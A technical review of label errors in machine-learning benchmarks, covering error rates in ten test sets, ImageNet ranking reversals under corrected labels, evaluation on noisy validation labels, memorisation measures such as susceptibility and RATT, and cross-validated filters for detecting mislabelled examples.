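### Ten test sets

The broadest study of natural errors is *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021). It used confident learning, the algorithm behind Cleanlab, to flag suspect labels in ten popular datasets. Five crowd workers then looked at each flagged example and chose the given label, the algorithm's proposed label, both, or neither. A label counted as wrong if fewer than three workers agreed with it. For QuickDraw and Amazon Reviews, the workers checked only a random sample of the flagged examples.

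| Dataset | Source of labels | Examples | Flagged | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Digit the writer was asked to copy | 10,000 | 100 | 0.15% |
| CIFAR-10 | Search term, checked by people | 10,000 | 275 | 0.54% |
| CIFAR-100 | Search term, checked by people | 10,000 | 2,235 | 5.85% |
| Caltech-256 | Image search, checked by people | 29,780 | 2,360 | 1.54% |
| ImageNet | Image search, checked by crowd workers | 50,000 | 5,440 | 5.83% |
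| QuickDraw | Word the player was asked to draw | 50.4 million | 6.8 million | 10.12% |
| 20 Newsgroups | Newsgroup of the post | 7,532 | 93 | 1.09% |
| IMDB | Reviewer's rating | 25,000 | 1,310 | 2.90% |
| Amazon Reviews | Reviewer's rating | 10.0 million | 533,249 | 3.90% |
| AudioSet | Votes of three listeners | 20,371 | 307 | 1.35% |

The average label error rate is 3.3%. This is a lower bound, because crowd workers checked only the examples the algorithm had flagged. To estimate how many errors the algorithm missed in ImageNet, the three authors and an experienced labeller reviewed 934 flagged images and 1,000 unflagged ones. They spent about 67 seconds on each image, compared with 5 seconds for a crowd worker. They judged 41% of the flagged labels and 16% of the unflagged ones to be wrong. Since 89% of the images were unflagged, the missed errors amount to about 14% of the dataset,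 which brings the total error rate to around 20%.

That total depends heavily on what counts as an error. In 91 of the 160 unflagged images with a problem, the given label was right but the proposed label also applied. If such images count as correctly labelled, the review's figures imply an error rate of about 9%. Volkov and colleagues used a similar definition when they relabelled all 50,000 images, and found that about 12% had a wrong label, including 3.8% that show no object from any ImageNet class.

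### The ranking reversal

Northcutt and colleagues then tested 34 pretrained networks on the 1,428 ImageNet images for which most workers preferred the label proposed by the algorithm. The networks that scored highest against the given labels tended to score lowest against the corrected ones. With the corrected labels, NASNet-large, a big network designed by automated search, fell from 1st to 29th, and ResNet-18 rose from last to 1st.

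The table shows some of these results. It also gives accuracy on the whole validation set, as reported in *Benchmarking Keras and PyTorch Pre-Trained Models* (Northcutt, 2019). Keras and PyTorch are software libraries that each supply their own trained copies of standard networks.

| Network | Whole set, given labels | 1,428 images, given labels | 1,428 images, corrected labels | Change in rank |
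|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASNet-large (Keras) | 80.8% | 19.6% | 66.3% | 1 → 29 |
| ResNet-152 (PyTorch) | 77.6% | 15.3% | 70.5% | 5 → 16 |
| ResNet-101 (PyTorch) | 76.6% | 14.6% | 72.0% | 11 → 9 |
| ResNet-50 (PyTorch) | 75.1% | 13.5% | 73.7% | 20 → 2 |
| ResNet-50 (Keras) | 70.4% | 14.9% | 66.8% | 9 → 28 |
| ResNet-34 (PyTorch) | 72.3% | 13.2% | 72.6% | 21 → 5 |
| ResNet-18 (PyTorch) | 68.4% | 6.5% | 82.4% | 34 → 1 |
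| AlexNet (PyTorch) | 54.5% | 11.1% | 59.0% | 31 → 34 |

NASNet scored 16.1 points lower than ResNet-18 on the corrected labels. Its predictions matched the wrong given label more often, which accounts for 13.1 of those points. The other 3 come from predictions that matched neither label. The reversal persisted when Northcutt and colleagues required four or all five workers to agree on the correction, but disappeared when they counted a network as right if the label was among its top five predictions.

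"Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks" reports the same pattern for 13 networks on CIFAR-10, where VGG-11 beat the deeper VGG-19 on corrected labels. But reviewers agreed on a correction for only 18 test images, of which VGG-11 got 12 right and VGG-19 got 7.

### How many such images would change the choice of model

The networks rank in nearly the same order as before on the whole corrected test set. The relabelled images make up only 2.9% of that set, after excluding images without an agreed label, so ResNet-18's 16-point advantage on them adds only about half a point to its overall score. NASNet leads by roughly 12 points on the rest.

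To imitate noisier data, Northcutt and colleagues removed correctly labelled images at random, which raises the share $N$ of relabelled ones. If a network's accuracy is $C$ on the relabelled images and $B$ on the others, its corrected accuracy is

$$A(N)=N\,C+(1-N)\,B.$$

ResNet-18 overtakes ResNet-50 when its advantage on the relabelled images outweighs its disadvantage on the others:

$$N^*=\frac{B_{50}-B_{18}}{(B_{50}-B_{18})+(C_{18}-C_{50})}.$$

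Northcutt and colleagues put this point at $N=9\%$, about 6 percentage points above the starting share. The published accuracies reproduce that figure only for the Keras copy of ResNet-50. Its estimated lead on the ordinary images is about 1.8 points and its deficit on the relabelled ones is 15.6 points, so $N^*=1.8/(1.8+15.6)\approx10\%$. For the PyTorch copy, the lead is about 6.7 points and the deficit is 8.7 points, so $N^*\approx43\%$.

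These estimates treat the 1,488 images without an agreed label like the others, because the networks' accuracy on those images alone is unknown. This assumption cannot explain the difference, because the crossing would be at about 30% even if the PyTorch ResNet-50 had matched every given label on those images and ResNet-18 had matched none. NASNet would fall behind ResNet-18 only at about 44%. The claim that a small increase in errors changes which model is best therefore appears to rest on a weak copy of ResNet-50.

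### Size, software and selection

The networks were not trained on these test images, so they cannot have memorised the individual labels. A network that predicts the wrong given label must either have learned a pattern that leads to it or have confused two similar classes. Northcutt and colleagues leave three explanations open. Larger networks may fit systematic errors in the training labels more closely and carry them over to new images. Researchers may have tuned recent designs on this validation set, which would favour networks that reproduce its errors. Larger networks may also be more sensitive to differences between the labels they learned from and the corrected ones.

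The comparison is also a poor test of capacity. VGG-19 has about 144 million parameters and NASNet-large has 89 million, but one version of VGG-19 ranked third on the corrected labels. AlexNet and two very small SqueezeNets stayed in the last three places. Seven designs appeared in both PyTorch and Keras, and six of them did worse in Keras. The two versions of ResNet-50 differed by 6.9 points, which is nearly as large as the gap between the PyTorch version and NASNet, which came only from Keras.

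Comparisons between networks from the same family and library are cleaner. From ResNet-34 to ResNet-152, agreement with the wrong labels rose steadily with depth, but by only 2 points in total, and accuracy on corrected labels fell by about 2 points. Among VGG networks with batch normalisation (a technique that stabilises training), the 19-layer version did slightly better on corrected labels than the 11-layer one. ResNet-18 is an outlier that agreed with the wrong labels less than half as often as ResNet-34, and it accounts for much of the reversal's size.

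How the images were chosen may also explain some of the pattern. The algorithm flagged an image when a ResNet-50 gave its label a low probability compared with another class. If that network had learned a wrong label and predicted it confidently, the algorithm would have missed the image. The 1,428 images therefore probably understate how often networks similar to the ResNet-50 repeat wrong labels, with a smaller bias for a network as different as NASNet. The images are also unusually easy for ResNet-18, which was right on 82% of them but on only 68% of the whole set.

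The corrected labels also came from the flagging model, because workers could accept its proposed label but could not suggest a third class. On images that both groups reviewed, workers accepted the proposed label for 24.7% and experts for 17.7%. Some of the difference comes from images where the experts thought neither label fitted. A better network that predicted the correct third class for such an image would have been scored as wrong.

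### Newer models and complete relabelling

Volkov and colleagues avoided this kind of selection by relabelling every image in the validation set. The table compares accuracy on images with one labelled object, grouped by whether the annotators kept or changed the original label.

| Model | Trained on | Label kept (28,685 images) | Label changed (2,763 images) |
|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-02 | ImageNet labels | 96.9% | 35.6% |
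| EfficientNet-L2 | ImageNet labels | 96.0% | 36.3% |
| EfficientNetV2 | ImageNet labels | 93.8% | 36.7% |
| SigLIP2-g | Images with text | 94.2% | 42.6% |
| SigLIP2 | Images with text | 93.6% | 43.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | Multimodal language model | 80.9% | 46.1% |
| Gemma 4 | Multimodal language model | 77.2% | 45.9% |

The order reverses again, but the main difference is between models trained on ImageNet's labels and the rest. SigLIP2 and its larger version, SigLIP2-g, differ by less than half a point on the changed labels, well within sampling error. On all images that show an ImageNet object, EVA-02 still ranks first with the new labels, at 91.4%.

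The same group examined the role of training labels more closely in an earlier paper, *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2026). They relabelled 625 of the classes and tested 13 models. On single-object images with changed labels, EVA-02 fell from 1st to 12th and InternVL3.5-38B, a multimodal language model, rose from 11th to 1st. EfficientNet-L2 scored only 27%, although its training was meant to make it robust to label noise.

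The study also tested two classifiers based on DINOv3, a family of image models that learn without class labels. One matched images to the names of the classes and scored 36.0% on the changed labels. The other took a vote among the 11 most similar ImageNet training images and scored 27.1%, but it did better than the first where the label had not changed. We would expect this pattern if similar training images often carry the same wrong label. However, the voting classifier also used a much larger network, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the labels.

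Annotators in both projects could see predictions from image-text models, and in a later round of checks Volkov and colleagues also showed them predictions from multimodal language models. This may have favoured models of the same kinds. The annotators also revised class definitions to suit the validation images, which may not match the definitions used in the training set. Some apparent errors by ImageNet-trained models could come from this mismatch.

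Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, tests whether model rankings stay similar when the label error rate is high. ImageNet-Hard is a benchmark built from images that a strong model could not classify, a selection method that also picks up mislabelled images. According to Volkov and colleagues' relabelling, 32% of the images it took from ImageNet had no correct label. Guo rescored 103 models on the benchmark's images that show an ImageNet class, accepting only the classes that the annotators had found. Roughly a fifth of these images had a wrong original label, well above 9%. Yet more than 96% of pairs of models kept their order, and the top ten moved by at most two places.

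The best model's accuracy rose only from 64.3% to 65.3%, but the new labels turned 26% of its original errors into correct answers and 13% of its original correct answers into errors. In the latter cases, the model had matched a label for something that was not in the picture. Because the models varied so much, their unchanged ranking is weaker evidence about how similar models compare, such as two sizes of the same network.

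Other relabelled benchmarks give little evidence that large models are generally at a disadvantage. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) reported that gains on the original labels had become less closely associated with gains on the corrected labels, though the association was still significant. *RePOPE* (2025) corrected a benchmark in which models judge whether an object appears in a picture. The 8-billion- and 26-billion-parameter versions of InternVL2.5 both dropped to the bottom of a ranking, so size does not explain their fall. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) found that more capable models tended to do better on corrected language benchmarks, and the larger of two Llama 3.1 models did better than the smaller. But that paper scored models on whole benchmarks, which could hide a disadvantage confined to the mislabelled questions.

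### Training different sizes on human labels

A more direct test would be to train one network design at several sizes on human labels, with the same software and settings. Published sweeps over network size have mostly used artificial noise, and there seems to be no such sweep on Clothing1M or CIFAR-10N, Wei and colleagues' crowdsourced labels for CIFAR-10. Xue and colleagues came close in an experiment on car photographs with labelling errors from web searches, but they varied the density of a large network's weights rather than its width.

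CIFAR-10N is well suited to this test because every image also has its original, mostly correct label. Researchers could measure the memorised fraction at each width on the crowd workers' errors and on symmetric noise at the same rate. They could also hold out some of the crowd-labelled images and count how often each network predicts the workers' wrong labels. If larger networks learn systematic errors more closely, this count should rise with width under human noise, even among networks that have fitted every training label, but not under symmetric noise.

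## Measuring how much a model has memorised from held-out data

Researchers can check CIFAR-10's crowd labels against a trusted second set, but most noisy datasets have no such set, so their memorised fraction $M$ cannot be computed directly. Researchers instead look for signs of memorisation in the model's overall accuracy and confidence on held-out data, and in how readily it fits deliberately randomised labels.

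### What accuracy on noisy labels hides

Suppose the held-out labels have symmetric noise at rate $r$, there are $K$ classes, and the model's true accuracy is $a$. The model agrees with a given label if both are right, or if both are wrong in the same way:

$$\text{noisy accuracy}=(1-r)\,a+\frac{r\,(1-a)}{K-1}.$$

With ten classes and 20% noise, a model with a true accuracy of 90% scores 72.2% against the noisy labels, and one with a true accuracy of 80% scores 64.4%. A perfect model scores 80%. *Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2020) proves that, for a noise rate of $r$, the highest possible score is $1-r$ whenever the noise depends only on the class and each class's correct label is more common than any single wrong one.

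Swapping $a$ and $1-r$ leaves the formula unchanged, so a model that is 90% accurate gets the same score on labels with 20% noise as a model that is 80% accurate gets on labels with 10% noise (72.2%). Telling these cases apart requires a separate estimate of the noise rate. The formula is reliable for symmetric noise. *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* trained a network on MNIST with 36% noise, and its clean and noisy accuracies after each pass through the data lay almost exactly on the predicted line.

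Noise also makes accuracy harder to measure. For a model with 90% true accuracy on ten classes, an equally precise estimate takes about 3.7 times as many labels at 20% noise as with clean labels, and about 14 times as many at 50%, even if the noise rate is known. Chen and colleagues calculate that, with 1,000 noisy examples, there is at most a 1% chance that the measured score exceeds its expected value by more than 4.8 points. At 20% noise, 4.8 points on noisy labels correspond to 6.2 points of true accuracy. This bound applies to one model chosen in advance, so choosing the best of many models requires a larger margin of error.

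### When noisy labels rank models wrongly

Symmetric noise shrinks the differences between models but keeps their order, as long as correct labels remain the most common. *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* proves that no other kind of noise guarantees this for every dataset and every set of models.

For example, a dataset might have two equally common classes, A and B. Every A example is labelled correctly, but 40% of the B examples are labelled A.

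| Model | Accuracy on A | Accuracy on B | True accuracy | Accuracy on noisy labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 80% | 100% | 90% | 70% |
| Second | 100% | 50% | 75% | 75% |
| Perfect | 100% | 100% | 100% | 80% |

The second model scores higher on the noisy labels despite making more mistakes, because its mistakes on B often match the wrong labels. The perfect model still scores highest, as the theorem by Chen and colleagues requires. They also show that a model's true error is at most its shortfall from the best possible score, divided by the smallest difference between the probability of a correct label and that of a particular wrong one. Here that difference is $0.6-0.4=0.2$, so a shortfall of 5 points allows a true error of up to 25%, which is the second model's error.

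Accuracy on noisy labels can be a seriously misleading guide to choosing a model. *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* grew decision trees of different depths on data where noise had moved 42% of the labels to one particular wrong class. The depth with the best accuracy on the noisy labels had a true accuracy 18% below that of the best depth. But when neural networks were trained on the same data, their accuracy on clean and noisy labels peaked at almost the same time. Across ten noisy datasets and six loss functions, stopping by noisy labels did as well as stopping by clean ones in 93% of settings. The paper does not fully explain this result, and its criterion was lenient, counting the two methods as equal if their uncertainty ranges from three runs overlapped. In one setting, accuracy averaged 53.9% when stopping by noisy labels and 75.1% when stopping by clean ones, but the runs varied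 so much that the ranges still overlapped.

The result was similar on Clothing1M, where the label errors occurred naturally. Chen and colleagues used 14,000 validation images to choose when to stop training a ResNet-50, and its test accuracy was 69.0% with clean validation labels and 69.1% with noisy ones. In all these successful cases, the validation labels were used to choose among versions of one network from a single run. *Active label cleaning for improved dataset quality under resource constraints* (2021) compared two training methods on a validation set with 40% noise, and their ranking depended strongly on how the errors had arisen. Relabelling the most suspect 10% of the set reduced the bias.

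A benchmark with clean test labels can measure how much accuracy is lost by selecting a model on noisy validation labels. *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (2025) records three test accuracies: the best during training, the average over the last few passes, and the accuracy at the pass that scored highest on noisy validation labels. The loss is the difference between the first and the third.

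### Why held-out loss can rise while accuracy stays flat

Accuracy depends only on which class the model ranks first, whereas log loss (cross-entropy) also depends on how confident it is. Suppose a two-class model gets 90 of 100 held-out examples right, all with 90% confidence. It is well calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches how often it is right, and its average loss is

$$-0.9\ln 0.9-0.1\ln 0.1=0.325.$$

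After further training, the model makes the same 90 correct predictions and the same 10 mistakes, but with 99.9% confidence. Accuracy is still 90%, but the loss has risen to 0.692, almost the same as that of a model that always gives each class a probability of 50%. Nearly all of this loss comes from the 10 mistakes.

Training tends to cause this change because the loss on an example keeps falling as the model assigns more probability to the given label. Once a network has fitted its training labels, including the wrong ones, it can reduce the loss further by enlarging the differences between its scores. Cheng and Spiegel measured an extreme case in which all the labels were random. Test accuracy stayed at chance, but near the interpolation threshold the average test loss was almost four times what it would be if the model assigned equal probability to every class.

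A rise in held-out loss shows that the model's probabilities have become worse but does not show why, since a model can also become overconfident on clean data. Dividing all the model's scores by a constant chosen on held-out data lowers its confidence without changing its predicted classes. If the loss then recovers, the rise was mostly due to overconfidence.

If the held-out labels are also noisy, the worse model can have the lower log loss, even under symmetric noise. For example, with two classes and 20% noise, a model that always predicts the true class with 99.9% confidence has a higher expected log loss than one that predicts it 90% of the time and is always 74% confident.

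| Model | Noisy accuracy | Loss on noisy labels | Loss on true labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always right, 99.9% confident | 80% | 1.38 | 0.001 |
| 90% right, 74% confident | 74% | 0.57 | 0.41 |

Accuracy on noisy labels ranks the two models correctly, but log loss on the same labels does not, because it penalises the perfect model heavily for each wrong label and rewards a model for predicting how often the labels are wrong. Noisy accuracy is therefore safer for choosing the model that predicts classes best.

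### The gap between training and validation accuracy

If labelling errors occur at random within each class, a model that fits every wrong training label must score lower on equally noisy validation labels than on its training labels, no matter how well it predicts.

The gap also limits how much the model can have memorised. Let $A$ be its accuracy on correctly labelled training examples, and let $A'$ and $M'$ be the counterparts of $A$ and $M$ on validation data. If both sets have the same noise rate, then

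$$\text{gap}=(1-r)(A-A')+r\,(M-M').$$

$A$ is normally at least as high as $A'$, so $M\le M'+\text{gap}/r$. At 20% noise, a gap of 2 points means $M$ exceeds $M'$ by at most 0.1. At 1% noise, the same gap would be possible even if the model had memorised every wrong label. A gap is therefore good evidence against memorisation only if it is small compared with the noise rate.

The MNIST network that Baygorrea and Gomes trained with 20% noise illustrates both situations. The table also includes the network's noisy test accuracy, calculated from the formula for symmetric noise.

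| Passes | Training accuracy | True test accuracy | Noisy test accuracy | $M$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 79% | 97.3% | 77.9% | 0.03 or less |
| 200 | 99.2% | 85.5% | 68.7% | 0.979 |

The gap grew from about 1 point to 30 points when measured against noisy test labels, and from −18 points to +14 against clean ones. The size of a gap therefore means little without knowing whether the validation labels are noisy or clean.

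A large gap can occur even when nearly all the labels are correct. Zhang and colleagues' fully connected networks had a gap of nearly 50 points on CIFAR-10's real labels, very few of which are wrong. If annotators consistently mislabel certain inputs and the model learns to do the same, $M$ and $M'$ will both be high, so the gap can be small despite the errors.

Chen and colleagues describe how the gap changes with the amount of data, using a small network trained on synthetic data with 25% noise. With few examples, the network fitted every label and predicted erratically. With more, it still fitted every label, but its predictions on new data were wrong about as often as the labels, so its true accuracy was close to 75%. With enough examples, it could no longer fit all the wrong labels, so training accuracy fell towards 75% and true accuracy rose towards 100%. A drop in training accuracy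 after adding data can therefore be a sign that true accuracy has risen.

In the middle case, the noise rate alone determines noisy test accuracy. Setting $a=1-r$ in the formula for symmetric noise gives $(1-r)^2+r^2/(K-1)$. *Understanding and Utilizing Deep Neural Networks Trained with Noisy Labels* (2019) proposes using this relationship to estimate the noise rate from test accuracy. For the MNIST network after 200 passes, the estimate would be about 17% instead of 20%, because the network's predictions were somewhat more accurate than its labels. A network that overfitted more benignly would give an even lower estimate.

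### Susceptibility to random labels

In a random-label probe, researchers give some inputs random labels and measure how easily a model memorises them. Random-label heads apply the same idea to a network's internal features, while simpler probes use only the network's loss.

*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Track Memorization* (Forouzesh, Sedghi and Thiran, 2022) begins by comparing two image classifiers with the same design. One was trained on clean CIFAR-10 labels and reached 95.4% test accuracy. The other was trained with 50% label noise and reached 58.4%. Each was then trained on one picture of a deer labelled "cat". The network trained on noisy labels memorised the wrong label after 2 steps, while the clean one took 99.

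They turned this observation into a measure called susceptibility, which is cheap enough to compute throughout training:

1. Take one small batch of inputs, either unlabelled or from the training set, and give them random labels.
2. After each pass of ordinary training, record the model's loss on this batch.
3. Take a single training step on the batch and record the loss again.
4. Discard that step and continue ordinary training from where it stopped.
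5. Average the drops in loss over all the passes so far.

With $W(\tau)$ for the model's weights after pass $\tau$, $\widetilde W(\tau+1)$ for the weights after the extra step, and $\widetilde\Phi$ for the loss on the random labels, susceptibility after $t$ passes is

$$\zeta(t)=\frac1t\sum_{\tau=1}^{t}\Big[\widetilde\Phi\big(W(\tau)\big)-\widetilde\Phi\big(\widetilde W(\tau+1)\big)\Big].$$

A high value means the model adapts quickly to random labels. Averaging over passes matters because many training schedules shrink the step size almost to zero by the end, when a single step would change the model very little.

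Across convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 with 50% label noise, susceptibility had a correlation of 0.884 with accuracy on the mislabelled training examples, which is the memorised fraction. Susceptibility can rank models but does not estimate $M$, because its scale depends on the loss and the step size. The theoretical support is limited to two-layer networks whose width must grow with at least the ninth power of the number of examples. Forouzesh and colleagues also checked numerically but did not prove that networks trained on noisier labels fit new random labels faster.

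### Choosing a model without clean labels

A model that always gives the same answer may also have low susceptibility to random labels, so low susceptibility alone is not enough to identify a good model. Forouzesh and colleagues therefore combine susceptibility with training accuracy. If a model fits few wrong labels, high training accuracy must come from the correct ones. When they kept only the half of their CIFAR-10 models with the lowest susceptibility, the correlation between training accuracy and true test accuracy rose from 0.608 to 0.951.

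They then split the models for each dataset into four groups, by whether susceptibility and training accuracy were above or below average. The table gives each group's average accuracy on clean test labels. CIFAR-10 had 50% artificial label noise, and the other three datasets have natural label errors.

| Training accuracy | Susceptibility | CIFAR-10 | Clothing1M | Animal-10N | CIFAR-10N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
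| High | Low | 76.0% | 61.8% | 96.4% | 87.2% |
| High | High | 70.6% | 57.9% | 92.5% | 85.4% |
| Low | Low | 52.5% | 51.3% | 91.2% | 77.9% |
| Low | High | 58.2% | 51.4% | 89.4% | 78.5% |

On average, models with high training accuracy and low susceptibility did best on every dataset. These averages do not show how well the method picks a single model from that group, which is what most users need. The researchers could not check $M$ on the three datasets with natural errors, so the results there show that susceptibility helps to predict test accuracy, but not that it tracks memorisation.

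The obvious alternative to susceptibility is a noisy validation set. Forouzesh and colleagues found that a small one predicted test accuracy poorly and had to be about ten times larger to match their method. Others report good results with noisy validation, but mostly when choosing among passes of one training run, which can differ by tens of points. Comparing many reasonably good models requires more precision. Susceptibility also leaves all the data for training.

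The two methods also measure different things. At 10% noise, some of the networks had memorised every wrong label and still had high test accuracy, while some that had memorised fewer were no more accurate. Someone who wants the most accurate model could wrongly reject one that had memorised them all because its susceptibility was high.

### Mixing random labels into the training set

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2021), in *RATT*, used random labels to guarantee a minimum accuracy on new data without a labelled validation set. They take $n$ labelled examples and $m$ unlabelled ones, give the unlabelled ones random labels, and train on everything together. With two classes, let $E_S$ be the error on the original examples and $E_R$ the error on the randomly labelled ones. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

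$$\text{error on new data}\le E_S+1-2E_R+\Big(\sqrt2\,E_R+2+\frac{m}{2n}\Big)\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4/\delta)}{m}}.$$

The argument has three steps:

1. About half of the random labels are wrong by chance. Training on them should make the model match them at least as often as it would match wrong labels on new inputs.
2. With two classes, matching a wrong label on a new input is the same as making an error. The model's error on new data is therefore at most its memorised fraction $M$ on the random labels, apart from sampling error.
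3. Nobody needs to know which random labels are wrong. The other half are right, and the model's error on them should be close to $E_S$. Since $E_R$ is the average over the two halves, $M$ is approximately $E_S+1-2E_R$.

For example, if $E_S$ is 2% and $E_R$ is 45%, the main part of the bound is 12%. If the model does not fit the random labels, $E_R$ is about 50% and the bound is close to $E_S$. If it memorises them all, the bound is 100% and guarantees nothing. The model may still generalise well, because a network that overfits benignly would get the same bound.

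The table gives results for ten-class tasks, using a multiclass version of the bound. The unlabelled set was a fifth the size of the labelled one, and the last column subtracts the 30.7-point sampling term for 90% confidence.

| Data and network | True accuracy | Main part of the bound | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 97.4% | 93.1% | 62.4% |
| MNIST, ResNet | 98.8% | 96.8% | 66.1% |
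| CIFAR-10, fully connected | 54.2% | 48.4% | 17.7% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 88.9% | 76.4% | 45.7% |

The main part of the bound is a reasonably close estimate of accuracy, but the full guarantee is much weaker, and weaker still with 100 classes. Adding random labels can also reduce the model's accuracy. The ResNet on CIFAR-10 could reach 92.3% without them, compared with 88.9% with them.

Garg and colleagues proved the bound for models that exactly minimise the number of training errors, and a similar one for linear models trained by gradient descent. For deep networks, they have to assume the first step of the argument. The assumption is plausible, and none of their experiments violated the bound. They also assume that the original labels are correct. If the training labels are noisy, the same reasoning would bound the error measured against equally noisy labels. The bound is also useful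 only with early stopping or weight decay, because otherwise a large network fits the random labels.

### An information measure of memorisation

Baygorrea and Gomes proposed measuring memorisation by how much a model's predictions reveal about label errors. Let $Y$ be the true label, $\tilde Y$ the given label and $\hat Y$ the prediction. Their measure is

$$\mathcal M_I=1-\frac{H(\tilde Y\mid Y,\hat Y)}{H(\tilde Y\mid Y)},$$

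where $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty.

The denominator is the uncertainty about the given label once the true label is known, and the numerator is how much of it remains once the prediction is also known. $\mathcal M_I$ is therefore the share of this uncertainty that the prediction removes. If a picture shows a 4 and the model's prediction gives no clue to whether the given label is 4, 7 or 9, $\mathcal M_I$ is 0. If the prediction always reveals the given label, $\mathcal M_I$ is 1. Computing it requires the true labels, so it is a reference for experiments rather than a test for ordinary noisy data.

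Their main experiment was 89 runs of a fully connected network with about 670,000 parameters on MNIST. After 200 passes, $\mathcal M_I$ was between 0.86 and 0.94 on the training set. On test images with freshly drawn wrong labels, it was only 0.014 to 0.031, and the researchers attribute even that to finite-sample bias in the estimate. The network had therefore stored individual wrong labels without learning anything that would predict new ones, as expected when the noise does not depend on the image.

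In these runs, $\mathcal M_I$ added little to $M$. Within a run, the two rose together so closely that $\mathcal M_I$ was nearly a function of $M$, and its value was close to a lower limit that follows from training accuracy on the correct and wrong labels. Its main advantage is that it has no chance level, but subtracting the chance level from $M$ achieves much the same. The two can differ in principle, since a model that predicts a third class chosen according to the wrong label would have $M=0$ and $\mathcal M_I=1$.

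Baygorrea and Gomes also tested a quantity that needs no true labels, called statistical complexity. It multiplies the normalised entropy of a prediction, which measures uncertainty, by its distance from a uniform guess. It is zero when the model is completely unsure or completely certain, and highest in between. They wrote down ten hypotheses before the main runs, of which five held and four failed:

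- Two summaries of the predictions should have peaked during memorisation. One did in all 40 relevant runs, the other in only 55%.
- Complexity should have detected mislabelled examples almost as well as the best existing score, but did far worse.
- The time of the complexity peak should have been stable under rescaling of the model's scores. It was not.
- The path of average uncertainty and distance from uniform during training should have been similar across random seeds. Seeds often differed more than noise rates did.

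The tenth prediction was that complexity would no longer distinguish noisy runs from clean ones after interpolation. The researchers could not test this as planned because no noisy run in the main experiment interpolated. Later runs with another optimiser contradicted the prediction.

One successful hypothesis was that stopping training at the complexity peak would beat two simple rules, but both rules were weak. The table shows how many points of true accuracy each rule lost compared with stopping at the best moment. Label Wave, an existing method, stops training when the number of training examples whose predicted class changes between passes reaches its first minimum.

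| Stopping rule | 20% noise | 40% | 60% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last pass | 12.0 | 30.8 | 52.0 | 66.3 |
| Complexity peak | 0.2 | 0.4 | 31.0 | 60.0 |
| 500 noisy validation labels | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 3.8 |
| 5,000 noisy validation labels | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Label Wave | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.1 |

A validation set of 500 noisy labels was enough to choose when to stop training at up to 60% noise. At 80% noise, a 9-point difference in true accuracy between two training passes shrinks to 1 point when measured on noisy labels, which explains why more labels helped. Label Wave did about as well without any validation data, but that result used its best setting. Smoothing its signal over five passes raised the accuracy lost at 80% noise to 5.6 points.

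Detection was measured by the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen mislabelled example gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen correctly labelled one. Guessing gives 0.5.

| Score | 20% noise | 80% noise |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity, first 50 passes | 0.707 | 0.401 |
| Variation in predictions, first 50 passes | 0.969 | 0.589 |
| Loss on the given label, first 50 passes | 0.998 | 0.722 |
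| Loss on the given label, first 10 passes | 0.999 | 0.977 |

Complexity and variation in predictions are at a disadvantage because they are computed without the given label, and complexity performed worse than variation. The ordinary loss worked best, especially before the network had memorised many wrong labels.

All these results come from one architecture, two small image datasets and artificial noise. A further 280 runs included Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, and noise that moved labels to the next class. Under that noise, complexity typically peaked within the first two passes at every noise rate, so the timing of the peak was of little use for measuring memorisation. No run used label errors that depend on the image. A model that had learned such errors as a pattern should have an $\mathcal M_I$ above zero on held-out data as well as on training data. Comparing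 the two values might then separate learned errors from memorised ones, but Baygorrea and Gomes did not test this.

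## Finding the individual mislabelled examples

A detector scores every training example by how suspicious its label looks, so that someone can recheck, correct or remove the worst ones. The training loss is high when the model gives the label a low probability, so it can serve as the score until the model fits the wrong labels too. A model that interpolates may assign 99.9% probability to every given label, and its loss is then about 0.001 whether the label is right or wrong. *Towards Robustness to Label Noise in Text Classification via Noise Modeling* (2021) reports that the losses of text classifiers form two clusters early in training, and that further training lowers both. Detectors therefore rely on models that did not train on the example, or on a record of how predictions for the example changed during training.

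Precision is the share of flagged labels that are wrong, and recall is the share of wrong labels that the detector flags. Precision depends heavily on the noise rate. A detector that flags 90% of wrong labels and 5% of right ones has a precision of $0.18/(0.18+0.04)=82\%$ at 20% noise, but only 15% at 1% noise.

### Cross-validated filters

Brodley and Friedl split each training set into four parts. They trained a decision tree, a one-nearest-neighbour classifier and a linear classifier on three of the parts, then compared their predictions with the labels in the fourth. They repeated this until each part had been held out once, so every example had three predictions from classifiers that had not been trained on it. A majority filter discards an example if at least two of the predictions contradict its label, and a consensus filter discards it only if all three do.

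Suppose each of three classifiers contradicts 20% of the correct labels and agrees with 20% of the wrong ones, and their errors are independent. The majority filter then discards 10% of the correct labels and keeps 10% of the wrong ones. The consensus filter discards under 1% of the correct labels but keeps 49% of the wrong ones.

Real classifiers share many of their mistakes. On the land-cover data at 20% noise, the nearest-neighbour classifier alone would have discarded 24% of the correct labels. Three independent classifiers with that error rate would all reject 1.4% of the correct labels, but the consensus filter discarded 7%. The table gives precision and recall on this dataset, calculated from Brodley and Friedl's counts.

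| Noise within pairs | Majority: precision | Majority: recall | Consensus: precision | Consensus: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 18% | 95% | 35% | 86% |
| 10% | 28% | 91% | 47% | 75% |
| 20% | 40% | 82% | 57% | 58% |
| 40% | 48% | 63% | 58% | 34% |

These figures treat only the deliberately corrupted labels as wrong. The original labels probably contained errors too, so the true precision may be higher.

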